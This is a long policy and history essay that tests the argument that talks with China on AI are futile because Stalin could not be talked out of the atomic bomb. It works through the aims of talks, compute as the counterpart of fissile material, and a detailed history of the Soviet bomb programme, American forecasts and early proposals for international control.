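# China's drive for AI and chip self-reliance compared with the Soviet decision to build the atomic bomb

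## What is being compared, and what is supposed to follow from it?

In August 1945, within weeks of the American bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet atomic bomb. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated at the United Nations over international control, which meant placing atomic energy under an international authority. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

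China published a national plan for artificial intelligence in 2017 and has since spent heavily on making its own chips. Beijing calls the policy self-reliance. It wants Chinese replacements for any foreign technology that another state could cut off. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes an effort to localise nearly every major segment of the chip supply chain. China is doing this under US-led export controls, which ban or require licences for the sale of listed AI chips and chipmaking tools.

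People compare these two decisions mostly to draw a conclusion about diplomacy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the 1940s proposals, reports that historians believe Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. According to Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down by July 2026, even as employees of the leading American AI companies were asking Washington to help pace the race. If Stalin could not be talked out of building the bomb, the argument goes, Xi Jinping cannot be talked out of pursuing AI and chip self-reliance, so there is little point in trying.

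### The futility claim

Written out, the argument is short. "Early" here means before the technology is mature, or before the rival has it.

1. The rival will build the technology whatever anyone offers it.
2. Governments open early talks in order to change that decision.
3. **So:** early talks achieve nothing.

A view close to the conclusion is widespread. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) calls it the "prevailing assumption" that cooperation with Beijing on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is impossible. But writers who argue for this view at length rarely rely on premise 1 alone.

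Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the most uncompromising version in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect China to join an AI arms control framework only to the extent that its leaders think joining gives them an advantage over the United States. They also expect Beijing to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the terms. They propose restricting China's access to the technology and going "as quickly as possible". Much of their argument concerns bad faith. Inspection might help with a rival that signs and then cheats, which is a different problem from one that refuses to sign, but Dodge and Hochberg think verification is impossible too.

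Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, holds a conditional version. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, calls an effective safety agreement "unattainable" as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking the terms. McGuire thinks tighter export controls could widen the American lead until Beijing saw a deal as being in its own interest. On this view, the rival's position can change, so premise 1 as written is false. But McGuire doubts that talks without pressure will change it.

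The journalist Sebastian Mallaby accepts a good deal of premise 1 but still argues for talks in a newspaper essay of April 2026. According to Financial Radars' summary, *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, Mallaby reasons that since Washington cannot realistically stop China from building powerful AI, it should trade away its chip controls for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from rogue actors. He starts from a view close to Dodge and Hochberg's but reaches a very different conclusion because he wants something else from the talks. The argument from premise 1 is weak here because its conclusion follows only if the sole purpose of talks is to change the rival's decision.

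### Three things talks can seek

The most ambitious aim is **renunciation**, in which the rival goes without the technology. This was the aim of the 1946 plans, under which nations would have handed over all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. A present-day counterpart is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would cap the computation used in AI training and restrict research into better algorithms, so that nobody builds an AI far beyond human ability in the near term. If premise 1 is true, talks with this aim fail more or less by definition, because the rival has resolved not to go without the technology.

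**Limits** are less demanding. Each side keeps the technology but accepts a cap on how much it has or how fast it advances. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Most proposals of this kind are for temporary restraint, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out, because a permanent limit would give up the benefits along with the risks.

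Whether a government determined to build will accept limits depends on what it is determined to have. One that wants a strong AI industry of its own can accept a limit that binds both sides, but one that wants to overtake the leader probably cannot, unless the limit lets it catch up. Washington and Moscow banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963 and signed a treaty cutting strategic arms in 1991, and neither had to give up the bomb to do so. But those agreements came long after the Soviet test of 1949, so they are evidence that a determined builder can accept limits, but poor evidence that it will accept them early. *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that such agreements are rare, and that a government which holds back its own industry may lose its lead to a foreign programme.

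The least demanding aim is to manage shared dangers while both sides keep building. In this report, **risk talks** are talks with that aim, covering accidents, misuse by third parties, loss of control over AI systems and military misreading. The idea is old in nuclear strategy. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization*, argued that schemes to avert surprise attack were "manifestly compatible with a national military policy, not a renunciation of it". A year later, Schelling and Morton Halperin gave what Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls the most widely used definition of arms control. It is based on potential enemies' shared interest in avoiding a war that neither wants and in limiting the costs and risks of their competition.

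Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the clearest case for this aim in AI. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two exchange warnings of new threats and methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Sheehan's rule of thumb for what to share is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Talks can also be useful even if the other side doesn't change its conduct. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials told the *South China Morning Post* that a dialogue gives Washington insight into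 Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

Premise 1 has no bearing on any of this. Risk talks can still fail, and McGuire thinks they might because Beijing may treat them as a way to bargain for chips. Sheehan shares this worry and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to discuss chips. Talks also face a technical difficulty, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. But these objections need evidence about how Beijing behaves in talks, and evidence that it is determined to build does not provide that. Even McGuire, who expects little of a dialogue, accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping a terrorist from using an AI model to make a biological weapon.

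So the futility claim could be right about renunciation, partly right about limits and wrong about risk talks, even for the same rival in the same year.

### Determination and capability

Premise 1 also conflates determination with capability. Determination is what a state is willing to spend and give up to get a technology, and capability is what it can build. A state can have either without the other. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an essay on American forecasts of the Soviet bomb, describes the Soviet Union in the late 1940s as the only state that could conceivably muster both the motivation and the resources.

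American officials badly misjudged Soviet capability. They thought that the Soviet Union lacked enough high-grade uranium, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, believed that exploiting its poorer ore quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques", as Zaidi and Dafoe recount. Someone who understood Stalin's intentions perfectly could still have made that mistake. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and think that a rival is unstoppable because it is catching up fast, when it may only be competent and might have accepted an alternative if asked.

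Debs and Monteiro (2016) draw a related distinction in *Nuclear Politics*, arguing that a state gets the bomb only when it has both willingness and opportunity. A state is willing when the security it expects from the bomb is worth more than the programme costs. Their "opportunity" is narrower than capability and depends on whether an adversary can credibly threaten to attack the programme before it succeeds. Their account of willingness is the useful part here, because it treats determination as something that threats and offers can change. A state facing a mild threat will not spend much on a bomb, and a reliable guarantee from an ally can remove its willingness entirely. Saying that a rival would go ahead "whatever anyone offers it" is therefore a very strong claim, because it means that no offer the other side could have made would have been enough to stop it.

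What would count as evidence of determination that deep? Four kinds are worth looking for, and they are not equally good.

- **Spending** is the easiest to find and the easiest to misread. Nobody was going to make money from an atomic bomb, so what Moscow spent on one was a fair measure of how much it wanted one. AI sells. Much Chinese spending on it would happen under a government with no strategic resolve at all, and the telling part is whatever the state pays beyond what the market would justify.
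- **Priority over other goals** is better, because it shows what the state went without. One historian, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, and the country paying for it had just come through a ruinous war.
- **Refusal of substitutes** means turning down an alternative that would deliver most of the benefit, for example foreign chips that are better and cheaper than the domestic kind. It can be ambiguous. A state may refuse because it wants its own at any price, or because it expects the seller to cut off the supply later.
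- **Persistence after setbacks** separates the committed from the curious. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, by Debs and Monteiro's count, and more than a dozen others had programmes with a military side at some point and stopped. Starting a programme, or announcing a plan, therefore proves rather little.

Even a state that passes on all four has only shown how it responds to the offers and threats that it actually met.

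### Why fissile material, and why chips

Capability usually depends on a bottleneck, the one ingredient that is much harder to get than the rest. For the bomb, it was fissile material. In a nuclear explosion, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Very few materials can sustain this chain reaction fast enough to explode. In practice, bomb-makers use plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

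Neither uranium-235 nor plutonium is available in nature in usable form. Over 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which will not sustain a chain reaction, and less than 1 percent is uranium-235, which will. The two are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by little more than 1 percent, so separating them takes an enormous industrial plant. Plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor and then extracted from intensely radioactive fuel in a chemical works. The Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise the US Congress, called producing these materials the first and most difficult stage of making a weapon, and the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, agrees. Once a state has enough of the material, simple weapons are easy to design and make, according to a technical appendix published by the American broadcaster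 PBS. By 1945 the physics was widely known, but the material was unavailable.

The scarce ingredient in frontier AI is *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, which takes a very large number of calculations. The draft treaty on superintelligence describes models trained with about 10²² operations as apparently harmless so far. An Nvidia H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip at full speed would need about four months to train such a model. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chip about three thousand years. Developers therefore wire tens of thousands of chips together, which is why access to chips in bulk matters.

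McGuire calls computing power the most critical input into AI development. Algorithms and data also matter, but as information they spread more easily than chips, which are physical goods made through a complex supply chain with few suppliers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Brookings finds that Chinese AI companies cannot match the compute of their American competitors, partly because of export controls, weaker domestic chips and far less capital.

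*Superintelligence Strategy* compares the way compute determines an AI's abilities to the way the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield, but the parallel is looser than it looks. A bomb has no yield at all below a critical mass, whereas a developer with half the chips still gets a model, only a weaker or later one. Denying chips to a determined rival therefore slows it down, but the rival still produces models at every stage.

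### What an analogy can and cannot support

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear case. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

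The 43 fall into four problem areas:

- **The early development of a transformative technology.** These works study the years around 1945, including the attempts at secrecy and the failed American plan for international control.
- **International security and strategy.** Here belong arms races, deterrence and the control of key inputs. One study looks at when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, and finds that the more complex the technology, the more trust the sharing required.
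- **International institutions and agreements.** Many of these weigh an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities, and most stress the limits of that model.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The models are nuclear power and other high-risk industries, such as aviation.

The futility claim draws on the first two.

Critics object to the analogy on several grounds. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military device, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls AI policy built on the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed" on that ground alone. Hatz lists other objections: software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably. Hatz also notes two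 gaps in the comparison of chips with uranium that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concedes. Chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and a trained model can spread once released in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel.

Hatz's central finding is that much of this criticism misses what the analogy is for. Researchers take concepts such as deterrence from the nuclear case, learn from it what to avoid, and use the bold proposals of the 1940s to get bold proposals considered now. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and sometimes researchers learn from a difference, as when a nuclear policy turns out to be unworkable for AI. This seems right, but the selection rules favoured authors who had already found the comparison worth making, so it is not very surprising that those in the sample find it useful.

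The futility claim, however, requires a closer similarity than any of those uses, because it is a prediction that Beijing will not be moved, based on the fact that Stalin was not. The two cases must be alike at least in whatever made Stalin immovable, and Hatz's defence of loose analogies does not cover such a prediction. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the early nuclear years amount to a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise learning less from the outcome than from how the people involved formed beliefs, reacted to news and made choices. For the Soviet side, that means starting with what Stalin knew, what he ordered and what he was willing to sacrifice.

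## What did Stalin order in August 1945, and how was the Soviet bomb built?

Stalin had reason to think an atomic bomb was possible almost three years before he made it a priority. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. They started from the same published paper that led British scientists to a similar figure, according to Stanford historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). Then Germany invaded, and most of the physicists moved to war work.

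A committee of British physicists had reported that a bomb was feasible in perhaps two or three years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, passed the report on through the Soviet embassy in London, and its conclusions reached Moscow that October. Nobody there acted on them. The German army was closing in on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation.

Two more warnings came in 1942. Soviet intelligence picked up signs of a German project, and a young physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics. Flerov guessed that the Americans had a secret programme and wrote to Stalin. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books expresses doubt that the letter alone would have been enough.

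The programme that followed was small. The State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, had been protecting submarines against mines and wasn't sure that the uranium work was a better use of his time. In *Letter from Igor V. Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria requesting additional support*, he later complained that the situation "remains completely unsatisfactory". The archive dates the letter to 1946, but it was probably written in 1944, since it discusses progress "in 1943-44". Holloway estimates that the whole project had about a thousand people, or fewer, in early 1945.

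For most of the war the Soviet Union had able physicists and excellent intelligence but no great determination to build a bomb, mostly because of the fighting. The resolve on which the futility claim rests came later, as a result of events in the summer of 1945.

### Potsdam and Hiroshima

On 24 July 1945, during a break in the Potsdam Conference, President Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Nobody wrote down the exchange at the time. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary remembered him saying thank you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, concluded that Stalin had not understood.

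Stalin understood that Truman was telling him about the atomic bomb at Potsdam. Gordin's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* cites Marshal Zhukov, the Red Army's commander, who recalled Stalin telling Foreign Minister Molotov that same evening that they must talk to Kurchatov about speeding up. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Stalin told his advisers that the Americans "simply want to raise the price". The wording of these recollections varies, but three Soviet memoirs agree on the gist. Soviet agents had also reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device around 10 July, and Stalin probably saw this report before he left for Potsdam.

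Historians disagree a little about how much Hiroshima surprised Stalin. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, thinks it was less of a shock than people suppose, because Stalin had followed the American research for years. Holloway thinks it was a real shock. He has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and he points out that Stalin brought forward his attack on Japan by 48 hours only after Hiroshima. The change of date seems better evidence than the memoirs, because it is something Stalin did. Both accounts can be true if Stalin knew about the weapon but not how soon the Americans would use it or how well it would work.

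### The decree of 20 August

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict for the State Defense Committee, the small wartime body that ran the country (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945). Its thirteen points set no deadline for the bomb and no limit on spending.

Stalin's August 1945 order set up a Special Committee of nine under Beria. Only two members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of the state planning agency, Gosplan, was also a member. The committee supervised everything from geological surveys to the production of a bomb, including uranium mining in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. A new agency under the committee, the First Main Directorate, ran the institutes, mines and factories. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as commissar of munitions to lead it.

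The committee had extraordinary powers, even for Stalin's government. It decided how much money, labour and material the directorate needed, and Gosplan had to include those amounts in the plan. No outside body could interfere in the directorate's work, or ask about it, without special permission. Beria also took control of all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs.

A case from 1948 clearly shows the bomb project's priority over other goals. The directorate wanted a site for a new uranium metal plant, so the Special Committee took one in Novosibirsk where the automobile ministry was building a car factory and had already spent 60 million roubles. It did not tell the ministry beforehand, and it ordered other ministries to supply the electricity, which was scarce in the region. The historian Evgenii Artemov describes this case in *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта* (2020)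 ("Components of the Soviet atomic project's success").

Artemov doesn't think the leadership wanted the bomb at any price. Men such as Beria and Voznesensky also had to answer for the rest of the economy, and one of Beria's deputies complained in July 1953 that Beria had told the builders to spend less and keep within the five-year plan. But by then Beria was under arrest and his colleagues were competing to denounce him.

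### "On a Russian scale"

Kurchatov met Stalin for an hour on the evening of 25 January 1946, with Molotov and Beria present. According to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion* (1946), Stalin thought small-scale work was a waste of time and wanted the project carried out "on a Russian scale", with the utmost assistance from the state. He told Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods or polish the result. Stalin said that all great inventions had been crude at first, and gave the steam locomotive as an example.

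Stalin also worried that Soviet scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived. He said that the state had suffered much but could still let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people, and most of its European territory lay in ruins. Holloway calls the decision to build the bomb an enormous exercise of political will, which seems fair.

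Kapitsa wanted the Soviet Union to develop its own bomb design, because he thought a country that copied its rivals would never catch up with them. Beria, Vannikov and Kurchatov thought an original design would raise the risk of failure and delay the bomb indefinitely. Stalin put speed ahead of elegance and sided with them. Kapitsa, who had already complained to Stalin that Beria didn't understand the science he was directing, left the committee.

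### From ore to explosion

The bomb project first needed uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough. Soviet geologists had barely looked for it. They knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia that could not yield very much. Meanwhile, the Americans were buying or carrying off whatever uranium they could, including about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to pass to Soviet control.

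Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, searched occupied Germany and found a hundred tons of uranium oxide that the Americans had missed. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors discovered large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the Czech border of the Soviet zone. According to Artemov, Eastern European mines came to supply 80 percent of the programme's raw material.

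The next step was to prove that a chain reaction would run. Kurchatov's experimental reactor used uranium and graphite, which slows the neutrons down so that they split more nuclei. The graphite has to be extremely pure, because impurities absorb neutrons. The Moscow factory responsible for it decided that such purity was impossible and sent poor graphite. The officials in charge of the factory had to explain this to the Special Committee, and one official recalled coming out feeling as if someone had just taken a noose off his neck. The factory then produced graphite that was pure enough. The reactor started in December 1946, with Beria watching, four years after the first American one.

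The Soviets then built a reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, that was large enough to make plutonium in quantity. Prisoners put up the building that housed it. The reactor started up in June 1948, and technical problems forced its operators to shut it down for a time, but a chemical plant next to it eventually extracted enough plutonium for a bomb.

Meanwhile Khariton ran a secret weapons laboratory at Sarov. In June 1946 the USSR Council of Ministers' resolution *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* gave it two designs to work on, both modelled on American bombs. One was a plutonium bomb like the one tested in New Mexico, and the other was a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima. The uranium bomb was simpler to design, and Holloway thinks the Soviets would have tested it first if they had had the material. But their enrichment plant did not work properly until after the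 first Soviet test. In September 1949 Beria gave its managers three months to fix it and advised them to start drying bread, which was what people did before going to prison. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947. Beria had to write to Stalin that they could not meet the date, and the schedule then slipped again. A CIA memorandum of July 1948 reported that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the summer before. Stalin kept the project going through two years of delay, which is stronger evidence of his resolve than the decree itself.

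On 29 August 1949 the team exploded a plutonium bomb near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with a force of about 20 kilotons of TNT. Beria drove straight to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether the two explosions looked the same.

### How many people, and how much money

The best overall figure for labour is over 600,000 people. It comes from official Soviet data for 1951, so it describes an industry that was already expanding after the first test. According to Holloway, it breaks down roughly as follows:

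| Work | People, 1951 |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | over 100,000 |
| Construction | over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment and plutonium plants | about 100,000 |

Artemov finds that forced labourers at first made up more than half of the construction workforce inside the Soviet Union. They were prisoners, prisoners of war, deportees and people repatriated from abroad. They dug foundations well enough but did badly at more complicated work, so their share later fell as soldiers replaced them. Forced labour was also common in the Eastern European mines but rare in the laboratories, where it made up no more than 5 percent of scientific and technical staff.

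Prisoner counts exist only for particular sites. *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* gives a figure of 2,295 prisoners, chosen for their skills, at the Central Asian uranium works by August 1945. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* cites CIA documents for a figure of about 60,000 convicts at the Urals plutonium site. The CIA figure is much less reliable because the agency was observing from outside and the year is unclear.

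Artemov says that only very general data exist on the programme's cost. They show it taking 3 percent of all Soviet capital investment in 1946–50, which is an undercount because it excludes what other ministries invested to supply the programme. He also reports rough estimates that the Soviet programme up to 1953 cost about as much as the American one up to 1950. The historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite thinks the Soviet programme cost more. Either way, the burden was heavier for the Soviet Union because its economy was much smaller.

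Three percent is still less than one might expect from a country that supposedly devoted its whole economy to the bomb. Perhaps the total matters less than what it was spent on. Electricity, pure materials and good engineers were all very scarce after the war, and the atomic programme had priority in getting them.

### What the spies saved, and what they couldn't supply

The most valuable secrets came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to experiment on, but they learned from Fuchs that some of its nuclei split spontaneously, releasing neutrons that can set off the chain reaction too early. A bomb that fires two pieces of plutonium together would therefore fizzle. Instead, a shell of explosives has to squeeze the plutonium from all sides at once, a method called implosion. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description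 of an implosion bomb.

This spared the Soviet team much trial and error. But they could not be sure that Fuchs was reliable or had made no mistakes, so Khariton's group checked everything themselves. Kurchatov could not tell most colleagues where his information came from. Many assumed that another secret group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

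Spies could not supply the uranium ore, tons of pure graphite or working chemical plant that the project needed. Soviet engineers developed their enrichment process largely on their own, and enrichment was where they fell furthest behind. Holloway believes the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without intelligence, only more slowly. He doesn't estimate the delay, and any figure would be a guess. Some of the most useful information was public. After Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb would work, and the US government had published an official account of how it had developed one.

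### Why the Americans expected it later

American forecasters nearly all erred in the same direction. Gordin collects many of the forecasts in his Asterisk essay, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows the agency's own:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves | September 1945 | in 7 to 10 years, at a peacetime pace |
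| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | in perhaps 6 years |
| General Groves | November 1945 | in 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | in 5 years |
| CIA | October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA | December 1947 | almost certainly not before 1951, probably not before 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

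The CIA repeated its last forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Documents at the National Security Archive show that its director later argued the agency had been only a few months off. That was true of the earliest date in the forecast, but the date the agency had called most probable was almost four years too late.

The estimate rested mainly on the belief that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. American analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little high-grade ore there, and assumed that Western restrictions on equipment exports were working. But from late 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was shipping very pure calcium to the Soviet Union, soon at a rate of 30 tons a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except to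 make uranium metal, and the quantity suggested as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore for a programme of that size, and didn't change their estimate of when the bomb would be ready.

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) acknowledges that earlier figures for Soviet uranium were too low. It raises the number of bombs expected by 1955 but does not change the expected date of the first one.

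The analysts also based their estimates on the American project's timetable, which left out whatever the Soviets had gained from spies, German scientists and knowing that a bomb could be built. Gordin adds that people with more secret information tended to make worse estimates. Groves knew that his agents had bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and this reassured him more than it should have, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

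Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down, including the uranium shortage and the ruined industry. In Gordin's view, he left out Stalin, who could impose hardships on his people that no American planner would have considered. This complicates the distinction between determination and capability, because a government that will send a hundred thousand people to dig can make use of poor ore that would be nearly useless to one that will only mine at a reasonable price. Some of what the Americans took for limits on Soviet capability applied only to a government unwilling to impose such hardships.

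### Why Stalin wanted it

The obvious motive was security. *Nuclear Project in the National Economic Planning System* (Artemov, 2020) holds that Soviet leaders concluded that only rapidly developing nuclear weapons could keep the country safe. Many of the scientists agreed. Andrei Sakharov, who later worked on the hydrogen bomb, wrote that he and his colleagues thought their work was essential to a balance in the world.

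But security doesn't explain the hurry very well, because Stalin did not expect war soon. He was demobilising his army, and he seems to have thought the next world war was fifteen to thirty years away and would begin with a revived Germany and Japan. Holloway argues that in 1945 Stalin feared American political pressure. He expected Washington to use its atomic monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement, and he saw Hiroshima as partly aimed at him. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says Stalin responded by refusing to give way on anything, since one concession would invite demands for more. A Soviet bomb would end the pressure, so he wanted it as soon as possible.

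Radchenko puts more weight on status. He argues that Stalin wanted the bomb as the mark of a great power and was never very impressed by it as a weapon. The Soviet ambassador in Tokyo had played down the damage at Hiroshima, and in November 1945 Stalin told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. In August, Stalin had called off a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido after Truman objected. Radchenko thinks Stalin was protecting the gains his allies had already promised him, and denies that he acted out of fear of the bomb.

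It is hard to know how much weight to give remarks like the one to Gomułka. Stalin had good reason to sound unafraid, especially to a foreign communist who needed reassurance, and Radchenko himself accepts that a frightened Stalin would have hidden his fear. If Stalin did think the bomb was overrated, he was also spending very heavily on a symbol. I would say Holloway's explanation fits the evidence best if fear of pressure and desire for status were easier to tell apart, but either would have made Stalin mind that the Americans had the bomb and he did not.

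## Would any American offer have stopped the Soviet bomb?

Probably no American offer would have persuaded Stalin to give up the bomb for good. Most historians agree, including some who wish Washington had tried harder. But the record is weak evidence, because few of the proposals reached Moscow.

| Proposal | Did Washington put it to Moscow? | The Soviet programme at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Niels Bohr's appeals, 1944 | No | A research project of a thousand people at most |
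| Henry Stimson's memorandum, September 1945 | No | Three weeks into the crash programme |
| Moscow meeting, December 1945 | Yes, but only a plan for a UN commission | Looking for uranium, with no reactor yet |
| Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | No, though it soon became public | About to set up a bomb laboratory at Sarov |
| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Yes | Starting work on two bomb designs |

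### Bohr's appeals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the American and British bomb project when he reached England. He thought the two countries should tell the Soviet Union about the project during the war, before anyone used the bomb, and start talks on controlling it. In a memorandum of July 1944, which he quotes in his *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he warned that without an agreement "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He also hoped that this shared danger would give governments a reason to trust each other on other matters.

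Bohr left out nearly all the practical details. Zaidi and Dafoe, who summarise each of these proposals in their study of the years 1944 to 1951, find nothing in his memorandum about stages, verification or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. When he did go into detail, in March 1945, he wrote that every major industrial and military enterprise would have to be open to international control. Stalin's government would have found that harder to accept than almost any other. According to an essay on Bohr in The New York Review of Books, he understood that an open world was not quite in character for the Soviet Union, but thought it essential to try consulting Moscow very early.

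Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He left the second meeting thinking he had made an impact, but Roosevelt was known for not disagreeing with people to their faces. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the main effect of the visit was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short note on the bomb project, which they called Tube Alloys. They wrote that the idea of telling the world about it with a view to international control "is not accepted". Another clause, in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the agreement, so Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photograph, which Churchill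 enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Others besides Bohr wanted an early approach. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes how Churchill rebuffed high-ranking British officials who tried during 1944 to raise postwar control with Washington. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science administrators, advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share scientific information with everyone, keep manufacturing details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections. The following summer the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, recommended telling Stalin about it before using it, but Truman made only a vague remark to him at Potsdam.

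### Stimson's bargain

In July 1945 Stimson opposed an early approach to the Soviets. In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam, he advised the president to go slowly with any disclosure and to look for ways to use the American head start to bring about political change inside Russia. He had changed his mind seven weeks later.

In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, Stimson proposed offering a bargain directly to Moscow, with British backing. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Russians and the British agreed to do the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one without the consent of all three. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

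Stimson expected the Soviet Union to take between four and twenty years to get the bomb, and it took almost exactly four. The date mattered much less to him than whether the Russians would by then be "willing and cooperative partners", and he admitted that approaching them might even help them produce a bomb a little sooner. But if the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he expected the Soviets to grow more distrustful and try harder to build their own. He suspected that they had already started, and Stalin had in fact signed his decree three weeks earlier.

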